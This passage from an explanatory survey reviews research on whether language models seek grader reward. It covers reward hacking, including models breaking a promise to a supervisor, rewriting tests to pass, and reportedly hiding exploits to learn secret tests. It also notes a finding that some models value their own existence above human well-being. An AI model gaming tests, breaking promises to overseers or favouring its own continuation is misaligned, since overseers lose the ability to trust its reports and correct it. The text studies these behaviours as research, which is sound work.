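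Another experiment replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The formula gives a gap of about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The individual rates are less informative, because reading about honesty seems to have made the models more honest in general. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks. A test with falsified reports gave a similar pattern.

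Among the options in the table, the behaviour best fits doing what the scorer would reward. Quotation marks don't affect whether a program works, so a model that switches to the grader's preferred style against the users' wishes is doing more than trying to finish the task. The results also count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves only habits unrelated to the grader.

But the study does not show that these models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense. The researchers measured whose preferences the models followed. They did not make the models choose between reward and a finished task, or give them a way to change the scorer. Højmark and colleagues' definition also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification. The evidence of a trend comes from a single training run, which included no safety training and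 used mostly short programming tasks. The method might miss reward-seeking in a new model, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before it worked reliably.

### What spreads from learned cheating

A model rewarded for cheating during training might learn one trick or a general tendency to satisfy graders. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by rewriting the tests. The invented documents never mentioned this trick, yet the first model shifted towards the grader on one style feature by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without the training. The second, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had independently judged that the first model absorbed the training more deeply.

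The effects can extend beyond the graded tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learn to cheat in the company's own training environments. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that rewarding behaviour the developers didn't intend can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt requests or permits the behaviour, so the model is rewarded for something it was allowed to do. Because this helps, it suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends on whether it sees the behaviour as forbidden.

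Other results are milder. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers trained on examples of cheating at programming. It gave no misaligned answers on their main measure, but an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model. They regard this as a possible early warning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's evaluations on o3's checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful cheating had stayed very rare in that stretch of training, so there was little of it to spread to other behaviour.

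It can be hard to tell whether a deployed system is pursuing the task or a high score from the scorer. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR, in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. They also report that METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

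### Preferences that fit a utility function

Another approach is to ask the finished model what it prefers, regardless of how it was trained. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer "A" or "B". It presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

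They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, with some random variation. Let $d$ be the gap between the average utilities of two outcomes, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the variances of those utilities. The model should then choose the outcome with the higher average with probability

$$\Phi\big(d / \sqrt{v_1 + v_2}\,\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, with the language model in place of the human rater. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 76% when both variances are 1.

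Larger models gave more consistent answers. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples were cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report that some models hold disturbing values, such as placing their own existence above human well-being.

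*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. This consistency doesn't by itself show that the models maximise those utilities, because a utility function can summarise a set of answers accurately whether or not anything in the model maximises it. Rafailov and colleagues' result was similar, since every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. A simulated character with steady opinions would also answer consistently.

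A model's answers may depend on how someone asks the question. Forcing a choice produces a ranking even when the model would otherwise not take sides. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which models' scores on cultural values shifted with the format and wording of the questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) makes a related argument about deployment context. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test that varies one property of an outcome in seven steps. For example, if a model prefers saving more lives, its preference for the outcome should grow with each increase in the number of lives saved.

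Amounts are harder to keep consistent than rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But the inconsistency is a risk when such judgements are used as a reward or as payoffs in a search like Gao's.

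The most direct challenge is that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked without working towards the ones it ranks highest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour, and describes the result in its subtitle as a "utility-behavior gap".
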